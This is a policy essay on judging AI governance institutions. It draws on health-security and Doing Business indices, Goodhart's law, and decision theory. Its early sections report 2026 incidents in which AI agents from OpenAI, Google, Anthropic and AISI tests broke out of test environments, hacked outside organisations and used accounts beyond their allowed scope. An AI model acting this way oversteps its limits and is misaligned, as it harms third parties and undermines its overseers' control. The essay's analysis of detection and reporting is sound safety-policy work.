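The Commission's AI Office used its powers in August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, which put him closer to the events, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

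One set of requests concerned training data and copyright, and the other covered model security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the companies that received the safety questions, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Neither Mondaq nor Mätzler links the requests to the Hugging Face incident. If they were a response to it, the office took 34 days from OpenAI's admission to act. If the office had planned them anyway, they are not evidence of how it reacts to an emergency. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could speed up detection and notification in future cases, because employees who see a warning sign no longer have to rely on managers to pass it on.

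In June, the US government showed how quickly a state can act when it wants to by imposing export controls that made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a public body stopping a frontier developer from doing something. It shows that the legal power exists and that a leading company will obey it. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the government used that power well, because the restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations that shed little light on the reasons for imposing or lifting it.

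Export controls would also have done little to stop the July breach. They can keep foreign customers from using a model, but the model that attacked Hugging Face was internal and had no customers. A "kill switch", which American lawmakers were proposing by the end of July, might not have helped much either, because OpenAI could already shut its agents down and began to do so once it noticed them.

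### What five cases can establish

A case can show whether a mechanism works in use, and one failure is often enough to show that it doesn't. After September 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that the Services Australia inbox was an adequate way to receive an urgent warning.

A success proves much less than a failure. AISI's staff shut down their test within an hour, but a procedure that fails 95% of the time would still work once in 20 attempts. Three successes in a row would be better evidence, though a procedure that fails 63% of the time would still produce them about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05). Institutions can't wait for enough real emergencies to get stronger evidence, so they would have to run drills, such as sending a realistic warning to an agency's public inbox on a Friday night and timing the reply.

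Some of the five cases involved the same contractor, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Irregular, the contractor in Google's case, also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. It confirmed that these breaches, along with others at Meta and OpenAI, were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A database could therefore record one contractor's mistake as a run of failures across the industry. In July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern." Several more followed, but because of the shared contractor they added less evidence of a pattern than their number suggests.

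The companies also largely decided which cases became public. Google told the affected organisations and the federal authorities about its breaches, but it told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Without the newspaper's questions, the table above might not include this case. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the company thought the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected the mistake. This reasoning has some merit, since a duty to announce every harmless slip would make the serious ones harder to notice. But a near miss gives other developers the same warning as a disaster with much less harm, and Google was not a neutral judge of how harmless its own slip had been.

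Nobody knows how many other incidents are missing from the table. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, yet it later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A week after first disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

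### More incidents, or more reports

The number of reported incidents is the number that happen multiplied by the share that somebody finds and discloses. Suppose 40 incidents happen in one year and companies report 10% of them. The next year only 20 happen, but a new law raises the share reported to 40%. The reported total doubles from four to eight even though the true total halves, so the law appears to have made things worse.

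OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 probably prompted others to search for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its records, and Irregular alerted the companies it worked for. iTnews reported that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. All five cases were disclosed between July and September, which makes AI seem to have got out of hand suddenly, but the events themselves took place from April to July. Databases should record both dates, and readers should treat the latest months as incomplete, because some incidents from those months will come to light only later.

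Reporting was not the only thing that changed. Hugging Face found its intrusion without a retrospective search, and AISI said it had never before seen some of what its agents did. Agents became more capable at the same time as searches became more careful, so the two effects can't be separated using the incident count alone.

It is also unclear what to count. AISI's case could be counted as 19 actions in ten runs, a handful of connected behaviours, or one incident. Comparing rates per run is even more misleading, because AISI and Anthropic counted different things in different settings. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), and Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 (about 0.004%), which makes AISI's rate some 1,900 times Anthropic's. AISI counted everything beyond the scope of its test, most of which did not succeed, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions.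 AISI's runs also came from a single difficult exercise with internet access deliberately provided, whereas Anthropic searched a large and varied archive.

A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many incidents a search has missed. Two teams search the same records without seeing each other's results. If the first finds three incidents, the second finds four, and two appear on both lists, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six. The teams have found five between them, so about one is still missing. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If some are so subtle that both teams overlook them, the true number is higher.

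Anthropic and AISI were both arranging independent reviews by METR, and Anthropic's was to include access to all its transcripts. If METR searched the transcripts before seeing Anthropic's findings, it could produce the first rough estimate of how much a frontier developer overlooks in its own records.

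## What happened to similar scores in other fields

The incidents of 2026 are too few to test whether countries with high scores for AI governance cope better than others, but two older indices, from public health and business regulation, have been tested. COVID-19 broke out within months after the first Global Health Security Index was published, so researchers could compare countries' preparedness scores with their numbers of COVID-19 deaths. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows what can happen to a score when governments badly want to raise it.

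### First in the world for pandemic preparedness

Three organisations produced the Global Health Security Index: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, a non-profit in Washington), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, they scored countries from public information, using 140 questions grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. Some categories cover tasks such as detecting and responding to outbreaks. Another, the "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as effective government and public trust.

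NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (24 October 2019) reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 for 195 countries. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the UK with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6.

Those three countries then did badly in the first months of the pandemic. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) used data as of 15 May 2020 to compare 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They ranked each country on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The US came 32nd, the UK 35th and the Netherlands last. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between this ranking and the index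 ranking was −0.41, so countries ranked higher on the index tended to do worse.

Some of the outcome data in this study are plainly wrong. The recovery rate is 124% for New Zealand and below 0.5% for the UK and the Netherlands, presumably because those two countries recorded hardly any recoveries. But the three top-scoring countries also did poorly on deaths alone, ranking between 29th and 33rd, so the bad recovery figures don't explain the whole result.

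Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested whether countries with high scores detected their first COVID-19 case sooner and had fewer deaths. Early detection depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China, and the index added little to the prediction. The score did not significantly predict deaths up to 1 July 2020, but age did. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

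The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* attributes much of the early link between higher scores and more deaths to misclassified deaths, older populations and the virus's earlier arrival in rich countries.

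### Correcting the death counts

Governments had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) at 18.2 million, about three times as many.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Countries with a 10% higher index score recorded, on average, an 11% higher share of their deaths. A well-prepared country could therefore look worse than a badly prepared one because it recorded more of its deaths.

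The researchers then corrected the data step by step. The table shows the difference in death rate associated with a 10% higher index score. It covers roughly the first 300 days of each country's outbreak and adjusts for national income.

| Deaths used | Change in death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated total | −1% | −11% to +10% |
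| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

All the rows use the same index and cover the same pandemic. Higher scores were associated with slightly more deaths in the poorer data and with fewer deaths in the better data, although even the last result is only borderline statistically significant.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered 183 countries up to the end of 2021. The researchers divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if every age group had died at the American rate. This adjustment changed the correlation between index scores and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. After allowing for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79.

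That finding supports the index, but it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. The researchers used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They object, fairly, that those two sets rely more heavily on reported deaths. But all three come from models that estimate deaths for countries with poor records, and nobody can check those estimates against a full count. Some of the researchers also work for NTI, which helps produce the index.

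The US still did poorly after the adjustments, as 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower ratio. Adjusting for age matters most when comparing old populations with young ones. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it barely changed the order of the countries he selected.

### Trust, and a zero that the average hid

Researchers have also looked for factors that the index missed or underweighted. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, covers 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no association between the preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates, after adjusting those rates to make countries comparable. It did find that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, and lower still where people trusted one another.

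They estimated that infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3% lower with at least its level of trust in other people. These figures assume that trust itself prevented the infections. It plausibly did, since people who trust official advice and expect their neighbours to follow it are more likely to stay at home when ill. But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and a study like this can't adjust for all of them. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, reached a similar conclusion about deaths in a smaller group of mainly advanced countries.

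The Global Health Security Index included a measure of trust. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the US scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 59th of 195 on political and socio-economic risks. But high marks for its laboratories and disease surveillance outweighed that zero in the average, and most people noticed only that the US ranked first overall. The risk environment category later proved the most useful part of the index. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, it was the only category associated with fewer deaths under all three sets of mortality estimates.

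The best reading of these studies is that preparedness probably helped somewhat in the pandemic, but that a country's rank was a poor guide to how it would do. The index at first looked worthless partly because low-scoring countries failed to count so many of their deaths. Its better results in later studies may be partly because high scorers also tend to have effective governments and trusting citizens, which might have protected them even without the preparations the index counts.

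AI readiness indices would face the same difficulty in any comparison with incident counts, because better reporting raises those counts too.

### How Doing Business turned rules into a rank

The World Bank published Doing Business from 2003 to 2019, and by the end it covered 190 countries. The bank asked local lawyers, accountants and officials what a standard, imaginary company in the country's largest city would have to do in ten areas, such as registering the business, getting electricity and paying taxes. It counted the steps, days and costs.

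The bank converted each count to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × (worst − actual) / (worst − best). For the time needed to start a company, the best value was half a day and the worst was 100 days. A country that took 20 days therefore scored 80.4, and one that took 10 days scored 90.5. Time made up a quarter of the score for starting a business, which was a tenth of the total. Cutting the wait from 20 days to 10 would therefore add about 0.25 points to the country's overall score.

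The World Bank's Doing Business indicators mostly measured what the official rules required of a company that followed them. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared them with surveys of what firms had experienced and found almost no correlation. Within a country, some firms got a permit in days and others waited many months, often depending on whom they knew. A government could therefore shorten the official procedure without changing much for most firms.

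### Reforming for the ranking

In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that states responded to the World Bank's public Ease of Doing Business ranking by choosing reforms that would move them up. In India, one of their cases, Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a goal of reaching the top 50, and ministries worked together to meet it. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one.

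Part of that rise came from changes in the bank's method. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the scores with a constant method and attributed most of India's 30-place jump in the 2018 edition to those changes. The bank also collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

Defenders of the ranking reply that a reform can be useful whatever its motive. A shopkeeper who registers her business in a week instead of a month is better off, even if the minister cared only about the ranking. There is some evidence that such reforms work. Mexico introduced faster business registration in different municipalities at different times, so Miriam Bruhn could compare them in *License to Sell* (2011). The number of registered businesses rose by 5% in eligible industries, and paid employment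 rose by 2.2%. Mexico began this reform before Doing Business existed, so the study shows that a kind of reform the ranking rewarded can be useful, but doesn't show whether the ranking itself was.

Critics also thought the ranking encouraged harmful reforms. The Oakland Institute, a group that had campaigned against the report for years, claims in *A Landmark Victory* that the ranking led governments into "a race to the bottom" on labour rights and environmental protection. This is an accusation, not a measured effect. The bank accepted part of the criticism when it dropped its indicator of employment rules from the ranking in the 2011 edition.

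### Changing the numbers

A government can also rise in a ranking if somebody changes its data. In June 2020, World Bank staff internally reported irregularities in the data for *Doing Business*, and the bank made them public that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). The irregularities affected the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

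China originally ranked 78th with a score of 65.3, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). The bank's corrections lowered the score to 64.5 and the rank to 85th, so a drop of 0.8 points moved China down seven places. At that rate, the reform that cut 10 days from starting a company would move a mid-table country up about two places. After the corrections, Saudi Arabia dropped one place, the United Arab Emirates stayed where it was, and Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th.

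The bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* reports the firm's finding that the changes to China's data appeared to result from pressure by the bank's leadership. Gold (2021), in *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, names Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive and later head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her in her post after reviewing the evidence. An article on an LSE blog reports that the investigators also strongly criticised Simeon Djankov, one of the project's three founders, over the 2020 edition.

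On 16 September 2021, the World Bank ended its Doing Business ranking, explaining that trust in its research was vital (World Bank, 2021). The attention that made the ranking influential also gave people a reason to tamper with its data.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Economists had noticed, for instance, that the money supply moved with spending and prices. When governments tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply, banks and their customers found other ways to lend and borrow, and the relationship weakened. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

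The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a related warning in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers may drill pupils on likely questions, and the pupils may get a worse education even if their marks rise.

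The same thing could happen to a public evaluator whose budget, after the first year, depends on how many model evaluations it completes. Suppose it has 1,200 staff-days a year. A thorough evaluation takes 60 staff-days and finds a serious fault 30% of the time, while a short one takes five staff-days and finds a serious fault 1% of the time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough evaluations | 16 | 4 | 0 |
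| Short evaluations | 48 | 192 | 240 |
| Total completed | 64 | 196 | 240 |
| Serious faults found, on average | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Share of evaluations that find no serious fault | 92% | 98% | 99% |

The total nearly quadruples while the number of serious faults found falls by more than half. The total is accurate, since staff completed all 240 evaluations. Staff find two and a half times as many faults in a day of thorough work as in a day of short tests, but short tests add to the total 12 times as fast.

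The last row is the most dangerous, because a minister who saw the share of clean results rise from 92% to 99% could easily conclude that AI models were getting safer when the evaluator had only stopped looking hard for problems. Judged by the share of clean results, the cyber range that AISI spent five months building would hardly have been worth the effort.

The total may have been a good indicator before the reward. If the evaluator had doubled its staff and kept the same mix of tests, it would have completed twice as many evaluations and found about twice as many faults. The reward gave managers a reason to change the mix, so the total stopped tracking the number of faults found.

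### Institutions that only look the part

An institution can also score well by copying the appearance of a successful one. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry ("isomorphic" means having the same form). The comparison is to harmless snakes that predators avoid because they have the coloured bands of a venomous species.

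The research group Global Integrity gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 out of 100, among the best scores in the world, but found a very large gap between those laws and what officials did in practice. Foreign donors had encouraged the reforms. They could read a new statute from Washington, but they could not easily see whether a customs officer still took bribes. Drafting a law was also much safer for a Ugandan official than prosecuting a powerful colleague.

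People who set up an agency by copying another's structure may sincerely believe that the right structure will make it work. Andrews and his colleagues argue that the copy can still make things worse, because it satisfies funders and so removes the pressure to build real ability.

Governments that want to be taken seriously on AI now have a template to copy, with an institute, a director, a few technical staff and a partnership with a company. They could have much of this without anyone who can test a frontier model.

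| Easy to copy | Much harder to copy |
|---|---|
| A name, a mission and a website | Findings that the institute's own minister or an important company disliked |
| A list of technical staff | Staff who can find a fault that outsiders have hidden in a model |
| A signed agreement on access | Dated records of the tests carried out under the agreement |
| A series of reports | Decisions that changed because of a report, and errors that the institute has corrected in public |

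Researchers could test an institute the same way they could test a technical standard, by planting hidden faults and seeing whether it finds them. This is the best single test of an institute, because looking impressive doesn't help it find faults. Public admissions of error are also useful evidence. AISI has reported both its July incident and the setup error in its hardest cyber range, and an institute that existed only for show would have little reason to publish either.

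A new institute might fail all of these tests in its first year and still be a serious effort. Copying is often sensible, since borrowing AISI's methods can save a country months of work. It would be fairer to repeat the tests after two or three years and see whether the institute had improved.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using several indicators makes gaming harder. If the invented evaluator also had to publish the staff-days spent on each evaluation and the number of serious faults found, the shift to short tests would be obvious by the second year. But collecting these figures would take staff time. If six indicators took 10 days each, the reporting would take as much time as one thorough evaluation. A longer list also gives a press office more figures to choose from, and the evaluator could raise the number of "serious" faults by relaxing its definition.

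Random audits work because nobody knows in advance which files the auditors will open. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the threat of audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. It also led officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the audits were less likely to catch.

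Auditors could check an evaluator by drawing 10 of its 240 evaluations from the year at random. If a fifth of the 240 were worthless, the auditors would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of drawing at least one of those. But they might have to repeat an evaluation properly to recognise that it was worthless, and 10 thorough evaluations would take 600 staff-days, half of the evaluator's annual capacity. Auditors who read only the records could finish far sooner, but they would miss a badly designed test that staff had documented perfectly.

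Another remedy is to keep the measure out of budgets, bonuses and promotions. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that strong rewards for the easily measured parts of a job draw effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. But removing these incentives also reduces the pressure on weak institutions to improve. Carol Propper and colleagues found that England's hospital waiting times fell compared with Scotland's when English managers faced tough penalties for missing targets.

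A published measure is also hard to keep free of incentives. Governments pursued high Doing Business ranks because investors and voters could see them, even though the World Bank offered no prize. An evaluator that wants accurate figures about its own weaknesses may have to keep some of those figures private, which makes it harder for Parliament or the public to hold it to account.

Replacing indicators from time to time limits how long anyone can benefit from learning to game them. The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, which surveys firms as well as experts, so it captures more of what happens in practice. Collecting that evidence takes longer, and the first edition, in 2024, covered only 50 economies. The new scores also can't be compared with those from earlier years. Running both methods side by side would have allowed a comparison, but the bank would have had to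 pay for two indices and keep publishing one it no longer trusted.

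## Why capacity is not proof of wisdom

Even if nobody could game a government's indicators and every score accurately reflected what its officials could do, the scores would not show whether the government used that capacity sensibly.

Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He defined cleverness as the capacity to reach whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom also requires a good goal. Aristotle held that moral virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the means right, but he also thought that nobody could have practical wisdom without being good.

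Aristotle held that good deliberation reaches the right end, in the right manner and at the right time. By that standard, a regulator has not deliberated well if it reaches the right rule five years late or the wrong rule in a month.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports broad agreement that a wise person knows or understands how to live well, but philosophers disagree about what else wisdom requires. Here, wisdom means good judgment about which ends to pursue and when to act. Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise, which doesn't fit this meaning and is hard to accept if wisdom is one of the highest virtues.

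Stephen Grimm's account of wisdom is the easiest to apply to a government. He thinks a wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where they stand in relation to it, and how to get it. If a government has decided to reduce AI fraud, indicators can help it see how far it has to go and whether it has the means, but they can't show whether fraud deserved more attention than job losses or surveillance.

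### Whether power is outgrowing wisdom

Some writers believe that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. People have usually learned from their mistakes, inventing fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. Tegmark argues that this approach stops working once a single mistake could be catastrophic.

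The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next century, and the risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000. These figures are his own rough judgments.

The evidence that power has grown is overwhelming. Ord relies on errors, near misses and spending to argue that wisdom is lacking. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Ord also points out that the body supporting the global ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

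These examples are alarming, but they don't establish a trend. The budget is an input indicator, so Ord infers a lack of wisdom partly from a lack of capacity. The fall in the world's stock of nuclear warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, is evidence on the other side. Nobody has a yearly measure of wisdom to compare with METR's time horizons, so the claim rests on an interpretation of history. It may still be right, because wisdom could improve steadily and still fall behind if power grew faster.

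### Bad ends, restraint and prevention

One argument against treating capacity as proof of wisdom is that capacity can serve bad ends as well as good ones. China issued its rules on generative AI quickly, but they require companies to uphold "core socialist values" as well as respect people's privacy. A regulator that can test whether a model helps with weapons can also test whether it criticises the government, and counting the regulator's staff or the months it took to issue rules would not distinguish between these uses.

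The best argument for building capacity is that weak institutions don't keep power from people who might misuse it. When no public body can inspect a model, its developer alone decides how much risk everyone else bears. But a capacity score still needs other evidence beside it, so researchers can also record the checks on a regulator, such as courts that can overturn its orders.

A government would sometimes do better to wait, but it can raise a count of rules only by making more of them. In 1865 Britain required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Britain would have looked like a pioneer in an index of road safety laws, but the rules held back motor vehicles until Parliament relaxed them in 1896.

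Defenders of counts can reply that restraint and neglect leave different records. An agency that has studied a rule and rejected it can publish its analysis, its reasons and a date for reviewing the decision, while one that never considered the problem has nothing to publish that predates the criticism. Counting published decisions to reject a rule would give agencies credit for restraint, although someone would have to read the documents to judge whether the reasons were good.

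Successful prevention also leaves little evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5% under a useless institution and 1% under a good one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 60% under the useless institution (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times) and 90% under the good one. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would, after those ten years, be only 60% sure that the institution was good. Reaching 91% would take about 56 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

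Comparing countries can sometimes show what an institution prevented. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Someone counting approvals would have thought she was just slow. But thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the US, which showed what her refusal had prevented. Such comparisons are rarer for frontier AI because companies often release the same model in many countries at about the same time. A public evaluator's record of faults repaired before release is better evidence of prevention than a year without reported incidents.

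### Judging decisions by their results

A good outcome can follow a bad decision. Aristotle noted that a person can arrive at the right action through false reasoning. A careful decision can also fail because of bad luck. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The doctor knew the same things in both versions of the case, but the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

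Baron and Hershey found the same bias in gambling, where luck is easier to recognise. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated his decision to gamble on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. After the medical experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they too had rated successful decisions higher.

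Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could try to match an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96.

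Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count, so their judgments were biased under the researchers' standard but not under their own. The researchers' standard is better here, because the participants knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. The replication used a single medical case, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be when people judge governments.

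Professionals may make the same mistake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be very informative. A government could similarly abandon a sound policy after one unlucky incident, or keep a reckless one because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Baron and Hershey themselves give the best reply, which is that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. They give space shuttle accidents as an example. Outcomes also become more informative over many similar decisions, as luck evens out. The public often knows little about why governments act, as with the US export controls on Anthropic's models, so it has to judge decisions largely by their outcomes unless governments publish their reasoning.

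### Disagreement about what governance is for

A neutral score would require agreement about the purpose of AI governance. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagines three children who each claim the same flute. The first is the only one who can play it, the second has no toys of their own, and the third made it. Each claim rests on a reasonable principle, and Sen doubts that any impartial argument would settle which should take priority.

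Governments have similar disagreements about AI. The EU's AI Act emphasises safety and fundamental rights, while the US testing centre, CAISI, has promised to advance American interests abroad. Governments might even disagree about whether a higher figure on an indicator is better. If a regulator makes companies hold back new models for 60 days, one government will value the time for testing, while another will object to the lost business. Changing the indicator's weight in an index would not settle whether the delay should raise or lower a country's score.

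Sen argues that people can agree that one arrangement is better than another without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. Whether a government cares most about privacy, security or trade, it is better placed if it hears about an AI break-in after one day than after 83 days, as Australia did. Comparisons like this can be close to neutral, but there are too few of them to rank every country.

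### Two readings of the EU's postponement

In July 2026, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay was 16 months for systems used in hiring. All five arguments apply to this decision.

On one reading, the EU failed to keep pace. It passed a law that it wasn't ready to carry out, then rewarded lateness by extending the deadline. Companies could have complied without harmonised standards, and those that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing over those that hadn't. A job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the EU had promised.

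On the other reading, lawmakers sensibly corrected a timetable that had proved unrealistic. Under the original schedule, companies would have had to guess what the duties required, and some countries would have had nobody to check the results. Enforcing the law on that schedule might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Lawmakers also kept the dates for general-purpose models and added a ban on "nudification" apps, so they were not simply retreating from regulation.

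*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses the underlying problem, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". As in Collingridge's dilemma, acting early risks locking in weak measures, but holding off risks waiting too long. Both readings fit this description, so we need more facts to choose between them.

| Fact to establish | Would support "failure" | Would support "correction" |
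|---|---|---|
| When officials knew that the timetable was unrealistic | Long before they proposed a change | Shortly before they proposed it |
| Whether lawmakers considered a narrower delay | They never examined one | They examined one and had good reasons to reject it |
| What institutions do with the extra time | Standards and authorities are still missing in late 2027 | Most are in place before the duties begin |
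| What companies do with it | They stop preparing | They test their systems and repair faults |
| What happens in December 2027 | Lawmakers postpone again for the same reasons | The duties begin on time |

What officials knew by July 2026 bears on whether the decision to postpone was a good one, while later events mostly show how well institutions carried it out. A hiring scandal in 2027 would count against the decision only if lawmakers could have foreseen the risk and gave it too little weight, though many people would call the postponement foolish either way. Even if no scandal breaks, unfair rejections may have gone unnoticed. Researchers could look for them by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity.

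Based on what was public by late 2026, the postponement looks like a defensible response to a problem the EU had largely created. Its lawmakers set the deadlines while the standards committee was still waiting for a final text. The case for seeing the postponement as a correction would be stronger if lawmakers had shown why a narrower delay wouldn't work. An indicator of regulatory lag adds the same 16 months whether or not it was a correction.

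### Possible signs of good judgment

Wisdom may still leave some observable signs, such as calibrated forecasting. When a well-calibrated institution gives many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

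AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range. If AISI had put the chance of a solution at 10%, its Brier score, where lower is better, would be (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, compared with 0.25 for somebody who said 50%. One miss proves little, but a public record of 50 such forecasts would be informative if they concerned things that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *Wisdom* imagines a cautious person who knows only a few trivial things and claims to know nothing else. That person is accurate but not wise, and the same is true of an agency that forecasts only what everybody already expects.

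Two other signs are changing a policy when the evidence changes and keeping a commitment when it becomes difficult. These can conflict. Supporters of the EU's postponement can say that lawmakers responded to evidence, while critics can say that they broke a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A government can reduce this problem by announcing in advance what would lead it to change a policy. Xavier recommends such "if-then" triggers, along with policy reviews at fixed intervals, in a proposed framework that he has not tested. If the original AI Act had set its duties to begin six months after certain standards were ready, late standards would have delayed the duties under the Act's own terms.

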